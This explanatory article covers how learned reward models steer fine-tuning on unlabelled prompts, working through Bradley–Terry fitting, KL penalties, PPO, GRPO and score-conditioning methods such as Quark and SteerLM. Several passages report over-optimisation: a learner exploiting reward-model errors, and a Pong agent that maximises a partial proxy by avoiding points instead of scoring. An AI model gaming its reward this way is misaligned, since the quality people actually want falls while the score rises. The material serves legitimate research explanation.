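# Steering fine-tuning on unlabelled data with a learned reward model: guidance, regularisation and over-optimisation

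## What a reward model is and why it is used on unlabelled data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate another model's output, such as a chatbot's reply to a question. Developers train it on a limited set of human judgements, then use its scores to fine-tune a second model, the learner, on unlabelled data, meaning prompts for which no person has judged any reply. The best-known procedure of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies have used to turn text-predicting language models into chat assistants.

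Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner produces an output and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the learner's weights to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. This takes a very large number of trials, and each one needs a reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave the example of an office-cleaning robot. The right measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. The paper framed this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but its performance is measured on all of them. One remedy it listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use it to estimate rewards for the unlabelled episodes, with some allowance for the uncertainty of those estimates.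 *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalised a closely related problem, in which a reward function exists for a few settings and the learner must succeed in many others.

Human judgements are also expensive. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks. He adds that many teams new to the work skip human data and use labels from an AI model or a ready-made reward model.

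### Fitting the reward model to comparisons

In the first stage, people see a prompt with two or more outputs and mark which they prefer. Each judgement yields a prompt, a preferred output and a rejected output. The judge does not have to write a good answer, which Lambert considers far harder than telling a good one from a bad one. The preferred output only has to be better than the rejected one, so it may still be poor or even incorrect.

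Developers then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y on prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

```
P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / ( exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂) )
                      = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ),     where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))
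```

With scores of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the first output. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training runs the rule backwards, from choices to scores. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

```
loss = −ln σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )
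```

With scores of 2 and 1 again, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chose the first output, and gradient descent widens the gap a little. If the person chose the second, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and the correction is about 2.7 times as strong and in the other direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an equivalent interpretation, in which minimising the loss brings the predicted win rates as close as possible to those in the human data. If 73 in 100 judges choose the first output, the fitted gap is therefore about 1.

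The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The added constant could also vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, so scores for replies to different prompts may not be comparable.

The rule's form is a convenience and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, does not imply that human values are literally a single number. The scores reflect the comparisons used to train the model. If every rejected answer was obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format or refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness. Labellers can also misjudge answers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of one who rewards a confident but wrong answer. Where labellers disagree because they want different things, fitting one score merges their preferences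 in a way that nobody chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the result to a hidden social welfare function.

### Scoring outputs that nobody has judged

The reward model is usually a language model slightly altered to output a score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets out the standard recipe, in which a transformer takes the prompt and the reply as input and the score comes from its output at the last token. Since the network can process any text, it can score any reply to any prompt. This makes the second stage possible, in which the learner generates a reply to a prompt from an unlabelled pool, the reward model scores the reply, and a training algorithm uses the score to change the learner's weights.

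*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 into a series of models called InstructGPT, using three sets of prompts. About 13,000 prompts came with demonstrations of good behaviour, mostly for an initial round of supervised fine-tuning. Another 33,000 came with human rankings of four to nine outputs each, for training the reward model. The last 31,000 had no human labels. The learner produced 256,000 replies to these, and the reward model scored each one. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, and because those pairs overlap heavily, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data when the researchers shuffled them all together. Keeping the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this.

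The reward model in that project reduced the labelling needed because it was used for several training runs. Labellers ranked an estimated 130,000 to 300,000 outputs, based on the number of prompts and the size of the rankings, which is about as many as the reward model scored in one run. But a single reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the rewards for learners of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, in two training variants each, and so scored roughly 1.5 million replies. Although imperfect, it picked the output that a labeller preferred 70% to 72% of the time, even for labellers whose judgements were not used to train it. The labellers agreed with one another in about 73% of cases.

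### Policy, reward and distance

The learner's *policy* is its probability distribution over all possible outputs for a given prompt. The *reference policy* is the learner's policy before reward-guided training. For a chat assistant, this is usually the policy of the language model after supervised fine-tuning.

The *proxy reward* is the reward model's score, which stands in for the *true reward*, the quality that people want. For most tasks of interest no one can write down the true reward, and even human labels can fail to match it. When the training data for InstructGPT was collected, labellers put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those. A reward model that reproduced every training label would therefore still have measured something slightly different from what the researchers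 wanted.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy:

```
KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) · ln( policy(y) / reference(y) )
```

The sum runs over all outputs y. Suppose a prompt allows two replies, A and B, and the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5. After training, the learner gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, where nats are the units used with natural logarithms. If training had not changed the learner, the divergence would be 0. If the reference policy had given A only 1% of the time, the divergence would be 3.82 nats, because the same trained learner would now favour a reply that used to be rare. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the first example's divergence to 0.51 nats. In RLHF,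 the average normally runs over the learner's own outputs, as in the formula.

### Training on the labels or on a model of them

Developers can also train the learner directly on the labelled comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model, using methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) uses this distinction to sort the methods for language models. Each update is then based on a choice that somebody made, but the supply of these choices is fixed, and they compare outputs from an earlier model. The learner therefore gets no feedback on the new kinds of reply it begins to produce as it changes.

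A reward model removes that limit because it can score the learner's current outputs, on any prompt, as many times as the computing budget allows. These scores add no information about what people want beyond the original comparisons and what the underlying language model had already learned from text. The scores on unlabelled prompts are extrapolations, and their usefulness depends on how well the pattern in the labelled comparisons generalises.

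*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) built a general research programme on separating learning *what* to achieve, which is the reward model's part, from learning *how* to achieve it, which is the learner's. The user then need not comment on every action, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm works out which actions led to a good result. A developer can swap in a stronger learner and keep the reward model. When behaviour goes wrong, the developer can ask whether the reward model had the wrong target or the learner failed to reach the right one.

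The programme rests on two explicit assumptions. The first is that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and the second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The authors concede that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, unless the user also asks for an explanation. They do not promise that the approach will succeed.

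The first assumption is more vulnerable because of how training uses the scores. A mistake in the reward model affects every output that triggers it, whereas a labeller's mistake affects only one comparison. Reinforcement learning then moves the learner towards whatever scores well, including outputs that score well by mistake. Past a certain point, quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is known as over-optimisation.

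### The demonstration of 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used Atari video games and simulated robots to test whether a small number of judgements could support a long training run, which had been an open question. Most of the tasks had a built-in reward function, which the researchers hid from the learner and kept for measuring the results. This let them compare the proxy with a true reward, which is missing in work on chat assistants.

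Three processes ran at the same time. The learner acted, and its weights changed to raise the predicted reward. A program picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from the learner's recent behaviour and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, declared a tie or skipped the pair. The reward model kept training on the comparisons as they came in, under the Bradley–Terry rule, with each clip scored by the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a judge answers at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. They asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons far more consistently.

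On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Some labels were synthetic, meaning that a program derived them from the true reward. Human judgements ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, but they did clearly better on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

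The seven Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, and on most games their labels worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. With synthetic labels, the learner nearly matched ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong, reached a similar level slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and improved substantially on SpaceInvaders and Breakout without matching ordinary training. With human labels, it failed to clear the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

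The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed, giving the feedback themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had people give feedback on only a small share of the learner's interactions. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the share as about 0.1%, while the paper itself gives it as less than 1%. In the preprint's Atari experiments, people compared 5,500 pairs of clips, with 25 timesteps in each clip. That makes 275,000 timesteps out of 50 million in a run, or 0.55%. At that level, labelling and computing cost similar amounts. The preprint estimates about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage, and about $25 for computing.

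In another experiment directly relevant to unlabelled data, Christiano and colleagues trained some reward models only on comparisons from the start of training, then left them fixed while the learner kept changing. On Pong this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the learner maximised that part. They concluded that human feedback should generally continue throughout reinforcement learning rather than come in one batch at the beginning.

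## Using the score as guidance rather than as an input feature

In the 2017 Atari experiments, the reward model's score was the learner's only reward, because the researchers had hidden the real one. A learned score can also serve as an extra input feature, set the learner's estimates before training starts, add to an existing reward, or influence the choice of action without changing the reward. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compared eight ways of using the same learned scores in the same learner.

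### Eight uses of one approval model

The scores came from people who watched a program attempt a task and signalled approval or disapproval as it went. An approach called TAMER uses one person's signals to train a model that predicts how much that person would approve of any action in any situation. This approval model is a kind of reward model, though it rates single actions and learns from separate ratings rather than comparisons. A program can choose its actions using only this model, by always taking the action with the highest predicted approval. In earlier tests such programs learned quickly, but many ordinary reinforcement learners eventually outperformed them. Knox and Stone wanted to keep the fast early learning while achieving better final performance.

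The task was Mountain Car, a standard small test problem in which a car starts near the bottom of a valley and has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out. The learner receives only the car's position and velocity as input, and it can accelerate left, accelerate right or not accelerate. Every step before the goal gives a reward of −1, so the total reward for an episode is minus the number of steps. The learner received this true reward throughout, and the approval model was used only to help it learn.

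The learner was SARSA(λ), an algorithm that estimates the total reward still to come for each action in each situation. In Mountain Car, this total is minus the number of steps left. After each step, the algorithm corrects its recent estimates using the reward it received and its estimate for the next step. The estimates were linear (weighted sums of features), and each feature responded mainly to one small region of positions and velocities.

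Knox and Stone picked two of the 19 people who had trained approval models, one whose model performed near the middle of the group and one whose model performed best. They gave each method at least 30 runs of 500 episodes. They tried starting estimates of 0 and about −120, which is roughly what a good driver scores. For methods with an adjustable strength, they tried four to six powers of ten and reported the best one. They had tuned the learner's other settings for plain SARSA(λ) and did not retune them for any method.

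The last column of the table gives the total reward over 500 episodes, with estimates starting at −120. The baseline is the better version of plain SARSA(λ), with estimates starting at 0.

| Method | What it does with the approval score | Result against plain SARSA(λ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appended feature | Adds the score to the features from which the learner computes its estimates | Worse with both approval models |
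| Head start | Trains the estimates, before learning begins, to match a multiple of the score on 100,000 random examples | No consistent gain |
| Reward bonus | Adds the score, times a shrinking weight, to the true reward | Better |
| Potential-based bonus | Adds to the reward a multiple of the change, from one state to the next, in the highest score on offer | Little effect |
| Added value | Adds a fixed multiple of the score to every estimate, both for choosing actions and for updating | Better |
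| Extra action | Offers one more action, which is to do whatever the approval model ranks highest | Much worse with the typical model, better with the best |
| Action biasing | Adds the score, times a shrinking weight, to the estimates only while choosing an action | Best of the eight |
| Control sharing | Lets the approval model pick the action, with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks | Second best |

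Reward bonuses, action biasing and control sharing beat plain SARSA(λ) from both sets of starting estimates, zero and −120. Of the three, only action biasing and control sharing also earned more total reward than an agent that followed the best trainer's approval model alone. Given 1,000 episodes instead of 500, plain SARSA(λ) got down to about 103 steps per episode from the zero start and 99 from the −120 start. Almost all the methods that had finished ahead of it after 500 episodes were still ahead, so their advantage was not just faster learning.

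Most methods did worse when the estimates started at 0, and Knox and Stone found the reason by looking at the first few episodes. An estimate of 0 means that the car has already arrived, so trying any action can only lower that action's estimate. An approval model that steers the car towards good actions therefore lowers their estimates first, which makes them look worse than untried poor actions, whose estimates are still 0.

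### Why the appended feature did badly

Knox and Stone suggest that the appended feature spread each correction too widely. The learner's ordinary features are local, so a correction made at one position barely changes the estimates for distant ones, but the approval score has a value everywhere. Suppose the score is 0.8 for the current action, the learner's estimate is 10 points too high, and the step size is 0.1. The feature's weight then falls by 0.1 × 10 × 0.8 = 0.8. In a distant situation where the score is 1, the estimate drops by 0.8, and where the score is −1 it rises by 0.8, although the learner has learned nothing new about either situation. Each action had its own weight for the feature, so a correction changes the estimates only for the actions the car has just taken, but it does so in every situation. Earlier research had found that algorithms of this type often learn poorly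 with features that generalise so broadly.

Their other explanation is that the learner's settings, including its step size, were the best ones for the original features and may not suit a learner with different inputs. The head start and the extra action also changed the learner's model at the outset, and they too were among the four worst methods. If this explanation is right, retuning might have improved the appended feature's results. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, because Knox and Stone kept the settings fixed so that a developer could add any of the methods to an existing learner.

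They also noticed that three of the four successful methods faded out, with the weight or probability shrinking by 2% after each episode. This leaves 13% of the original influence after 100 episodes and practically none after 500. An appended feature has no such schedule, so the learner has to learn when to stop relying on it. Fading cannot be essential, though, since added value kept a fixed strength and still helped.

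### How far the result reaches

Mountain Car has two input variables and three actions, and the learner was linear. A linear learner must give the approval score the same weight in every situation. Knox and Stone did not test a neural network, which could learn to rely on the score in some situations and ignore it in others. They saw no reason to expect different results from other algorithms that estimate values, but said they would need to check whether the patterns they found held on other tasks.

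In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) added a second task, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. They tested only the four methods that had worked on the first task, so their evidence against the appended feature comes from Mountain Car alone. On the new task, action biasing and control sharing helped again, and the added-value method helped somewhat less. Reward bonuses made no significant difference, even at the best strength tested. Knox and Stone concluded that it is better to influence the choice of action without changing the updates.

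Reward bonuses had already failed on Mountain Car under a different training schedule. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) trained the approval model while the learner was also learning from the true reward. Two of the researchers gave feedback for ten episodes, beginning either at the start or after 20 or 60 episodes. Action biasing beat the plain learner in every case. With reward bonuses, performance improved at first, but it collapsed within 50 episodes of the end of the feedback and took about 100 more to recover.

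Their explanation turns on what the learner adds up:

```
Reward bonus:    estimate = expected sum of (reward + w · approval) over all remaining steps
                 choose the action with the highest estimate

Action biasing:  estimate = expected sum of reward over all remaining steps
                 choose the action with the highest (estimate + w · approval of that action now)
```

If 100 steps remain and the predicted approval is 0.5 at each, the bonus adds 50w to the estimate, while action biasing adds 0.5w. Trainers usually consider an action's later consequences before approving it, so summing approval over later steps counts the same consequences many times.

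Action biasing also worked even with bad approval models. Some of the models in the 2011 experiment, used alone, would have kept the car driving back and forth forever from certain starting points. Learners that used these models for action biasing averaged 99 to 103 steps per episode, and those with better models averaged 98 to 104. The true reward corrected the approval model's mistakes. A chat assistant trained only on a reward model's scores has no second signal, so the finding does not apply to it.

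### Writing the score into the prompt

Language-model developers have had more success putting scores into the input, using a different method. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used this method to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce less toxic text.

1. The model writes a continuation for each of 85,000 prompts, and a scorer rates every continuation. For toxicity the scorer was Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is.
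2. A program sorts the continuations by score and cuts the list into five equal groups. Each group has its own tag, an extra symbol in the model's vocabulary.
3. The model trains to predict each continuation word by word, with the group's tag placed in front of the prompt. All five groups count equally, so the model also learns from the worst texts, under the worst tag. A penalty on KL divergence keeps its predictions close to the original model's.
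4. The model writes new continuations with the top tag in front of every prompt. These join the pool, the program sorts it again, and the top tag comes to stand for a higher standard.

At use, the top tag goes in front of every prompt, and nobody needs the scorer any more.

The model is learning which outputs go with which tag. By Bayes' rule,

```
P(output | prompt, tag)  ∝  P(output | prompt) · P(tag | prompt, output)
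```

where the first factor on the right describes the outputs in the pool. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are polite and the scorer puts all of them in the top fifth. Polite replies then fill half of that fifth, so a model that has learned the tags perfectly is polite half the time when it sees the top tag. If the next round adds as many replies again, 30% of the pool is polite. That is enough to fill the top fifth completely, and the top tag now calls for politeness every time. (The penalty slows this down in practice.) A kind of reply that the model never writes can't enter the pool, however well it would have scored.

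Unlike a tag, an appended approval score describes an action that the learner is still considering. The approval model therefore has to run at every step, and the learner has to discover by trial and error how well the score predicts future reward. A tag describes a finished output during training and serves as a request when the model is used, and the learner doesn't estimate values from it. A tag is also meant to have the broad effect that was a problem with the appended feature, since a request for less toxic text should affect the whole reply.

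### What the tags achieved

In Quark's main test, the model wrote 25 continuations for each prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic was 52% for the original GPT-2, 4.4% after training with PPO (the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF) and 3.5% after training with Quark. On story-writing prompts, which were not part of the training, the figures were 61%, 4.8% and 1.8%. Perspective API supplied both the training scores and these test scores, so the figures measure the proxy reward. Human judges saw a smaller difference. On the main prompts, they rated Quark's text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Against PPO, the split was 12% each way, although Lu and colleagues describe Quark as less toxic than every alternative. On the story prompts, the judges rated Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 15% of comparisons and more toxic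 in 8%.

Lu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Training on the top fifth alone, still with its tag, cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the text became much less fluent by an automatic measure, and a score for the variety of word pairs dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. When they trained on the top fifth without tags, the chance of a toxic continuation was 14.6%. Keeping the worse outputs and labelling them as worse therefore seems to preserve the model's range, but it also leaves the model able to write toxic text when given the bottom tag. The researchers suggest deleting that tag's parameters before a public release, which would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

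Tags were less effective where a more direct training signal existed. To reduce repetition, Lu and colleagues used the share of distinct phrases as the reward, and judges gave the results 2.77 for overall quality. An existing method that penalises repetition directly in the training loss scored 3.00, and the two methods combined scored 3.87.

### Requesting several qualities at once

SteerLM, a method from 2023, replaces the single tag with a list of ratings. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes the steps. Developers first train a model to rate replies from 0 to 4 on qualities such as correctness and toxicity, then use it to label a large set of existing replies. The learner trains to produce each reply from the prompt and the reply's ratings, written as a short line of text. When the trained learner is used, the line gives the best possible ratings, for instance 4 for helpfulness and correctness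 and 0 for toxicity. In the version described in *HelpSteer* (2023), the rating model had 13 billion parameters and the learner had 70 billion.

Quark trains on the model's own outputs in every round. SteerLM trains mostly on replies written by other people or models, with an optional final stage that adds the learner's own replies. The basic method therefore doesn't check whether a reply written for a rating of 4 would earn a 4. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that the original method does not enforce the requested attributes, and proposes a second version to address this. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that, in a reimplementation of SteerLM that differed from the original, the learner drifted far from its starting point and its text became very improbable as ordinary language. In the same test, a model conditioned on written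 comments from GPT-3.5-Turbo stayed close to its starting point, so putting feedback in the input does not always cause drift.

Tags also require a score to mean the same thing on every prompt, because Quark ranks replies to thousands of different prompts in a single list. Toxicity ratings roughly meet this condition, but a reward model fitted to comparisons may not, because the Bradley–Terry rule leaves a separate constant free for each prompt. If replies to easy questions generally get higher scores, the top tag partly comes to mean "easy question". Wang and colleagues avoid this by training their reward model on absolute ratings of five qualities, with at least three people rating each reply.

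Separate ratings let a developer ask for a reply that is helpful but short, which a single score doesn't allow. However, this depends on how reliable the ratings are. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' final agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence. Some combinations of ratings are also rare in the data. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so a model trained on these ratings would have few examples in which the two differed much.

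### Tags inside reinforcement learning

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses tags to keep a model's attempts varied during reinforcement learning. The models had to complete tasks by calling software tools over several turns of conversation. The reward was 1 if the system ended in the right state and the model had made all the necessary calls, and 0 otherwise. A programmed check determined this reward, so the experiment does not test how well tags work when a learned reward model makes errors.

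Zhong and colleagues built on GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. Fine-tuning on perfect demonstrations makes this more likely, because the attempts become almost identical. Zhong and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on a mixture of successes and failures, with a tag for high or low reward before each of its turns. During reinforcement learning, they drew a tag at random for each attempt, in the same proportions as in fine-tuning, so that the model aimed for success in some attempts and imitated failure in others. When the model is used, it always gets the high-reward tag.

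| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect demonstrations, then ordinary GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Perfect demonstrations, then GRPO with tags | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Tagged mixture, then ordinary GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Tagged mixture, then GRPO with tags | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Tags did not help a model that had not learned their meaning in the first stage. Most of the improvement came from that first stage, before any tags were used in the reinforcement learning. The percentages are consistent with a test of 80 tasks, so adding tags to the second stage gained nine tasks on Qwen and two on Llama, though the Llama gain could easily be chance.

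## How scores on unlabelled prompts become weight updates

Suppose the learner has four possible replies to an unlabelled prompt, A, B, C and D. Before training, it gives each with probability 0.25, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. A real language model has far too many possible replies to list, but four are enough to show the arithmetic of each training method. All the methods make A more common, and they differ mainly in how much of the information in the scores they use.

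### The objective and its optimum

If training aimed only for the highest average score, the learner would end up giving reply A every time. RLHF therefore normally charges the learner for moving away from the reference policy:

```
objective = expected score − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)
```

Developers choose the coefficient β, a positive number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the learner near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

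With β = 1, the untrained learner averages a score of 0.5 and pays nothing. A learner that always gives A scores 2 but pays ln 4 = 1.39, which leaves 0.61. The best policy lies between these two, and a short derivation finds it. Write π for the learner's policy, ref for the reference policy and r for the score. The objective is then

```
Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / ref(y) ) ]
   = −β Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )
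```

The expression in the inner square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum fixes that:

```
Z = Σ ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)          π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

objective = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)
```

The first term does not depend on the learner. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only when π and π* are the same. The optimum is therefore π*, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits one proof of this result to Peters and Schaal in 2007.

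| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| exp(score) | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Reference probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Optimal probability, β = 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

This policy has an average score of 1.49 and a divergence of 0.44 nats, so the objective is 1.05. Halving β to 0.5 raises A's probability to 0.86 and the divergence to 0.93 nats.

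Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt multiplies every exp(score/β) by the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling. The optimum therefore doesn't depend on this constant, which the Bradley–Terry rule leaves undetermined. An output with a reference probability of zero also has a probability of zero at the optimum, whatever its score.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) instead limits the divergence and maximises the expected score within that limit. In the example, a limit of 0.44 nats gives the same policy as β = 1.

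For a real language model, the sum Z runs over every possible reply, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Since developers cannot simply calculate the optimal probabilities and copy them into the learner, they use a sample of replies to adjust its weights so that its probabilities move towards the optimal ones.

### Policy gradients and PPO

A reward model's score does not directly show how to change the learner's weights. The learner writes by choosing discrete tokens (words or parts of words), and a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the chosen token as it was. However, the same change does slightly alter the probability of choosing it. Policy-gradient methods use this fact:

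```
gradient of expected score = average over sampled replies of
                             score × gradient of ln(probability of the reply)
```

The algorithm therefore makes each sampled reply more likely in proportion to its score. Subtracting a baseline from all the scores leaves the expected update unchanged but makes the estimate of it less noisy. A reply's score minus the baseline is its *advantage*. With a baseline of 0.5, the average score in the example, the four replies have advantages of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The update makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

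One way to include the KL penalty is to subtract it from the reward, so that each reply's reward is its score minus β ln(π/ref). At the start of training, the policy matches the reference policy, so the penalty is zero. If A's probability has risen to 0.5, its reward falls from 2 to 2 − ln 2 = 1.31. At the optimal probabilities in the table, all four replies have the same reward, 1.05. None then has an advantage over the others, so there is no reason to change the policy further.

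The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their log-probabilities. Implementations therefore penalise drift one token at a time, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, adds a value model to this basic method, along with a limit on how far one batch of replies can move the learner. The value model predicts the reward still to come at each point in a reply and supplies the baseline. To apply the limit, PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the learner generated it, and a typical limit is a 20% change. If a token had a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.60 gives no further gain in PPO's objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it below 0.40 gives none when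 the advantage is negative.

### GRPO

The value model is usually about as large as the learner, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token when only the last one receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, replaced it with a simple average in an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt:

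1. The learner writes a group of G replies.
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that reply.
4. The algorithm updates the learner with PPO's limit on how far each token's probability can move. It subtracts the KL charge from the objective directly instead of taking it out of the reward.

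```
advantage of reply i = ( r_i − mean(r_1 … r_G) ) / std(r_1 … r_G)

objective = average over replies, and over the tokens in each reply, of
            min( ρ · advantage,  clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) · advantage )  −  β · ( q − ln q − 1 )

ρ = token's current probability / its probability when sampled
q = token's reference probability / its current probability
```

Suppose a group of four contains each reply in the example once. Their mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is √1.25 = 1.118, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. This follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which averages the squared deviations over all G replies. Some programs divide by G − 1 instead, which gives 1.16 and 0.39 for the first two advantages. Replies in a real group are sampled at random, so the group might contain A twice and D not at all.

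The expression q − ln q − 1 estimates the KL divergence using a single token. The estimate is 0.19 if the learner has doubled the token's probability (q = 0.5) and 0.31 if it has halved it (q = 2). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and its average over the learner's own tokens is the true divergence.

The DeepSeek researchers used GRPO to train a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions. They sampled 64 replies per question and set β to 0.04. They updated the model only once per batch, so ρ was always 1 and the limit on token probabilities never took effect. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. The questions came from the supervised fine-tuning data, so worked solutions existed, but in this stage the learner received only the reward model's scores.

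They also tried a reward model that scores each step of a solution. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, tokens in the first step have an advantage of 1.3, those in the second 0.8 and those in the third 1.0.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1 the same advantages as 2, 1, 0 and −1, although the first group of replies is much closer in quality. Lambert points out that this gives extra weight to questions that the learner almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. With a learned reward model, small errors in the scores can also have large effects when all the replies are about equally good. Averaging over each reply's tokens creates another bias, since a bad reply of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth as much correction per token as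 a bad reply of 100. *OR Else* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that corrects a tendency towards longer replies.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Policy gradients depend on the differences between scores as well as their order. If the learner in the example computes the probabilities from one adjustable number per reply, the gradient for each number is the reply's probability times the difference between its score and the average. For reply A, this is 0.375. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 would rank the replies in the same order, but the gradient would be 100 times smaller.

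Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this problem in theory and in experiments. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the learner's own replies to a prompt. If the variance is low, the gradient is small. They proved that it also stays small for a long time, and that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

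```
( average reward variance of the initial learner )^(−1/3)
```

This applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer, other things being equal.

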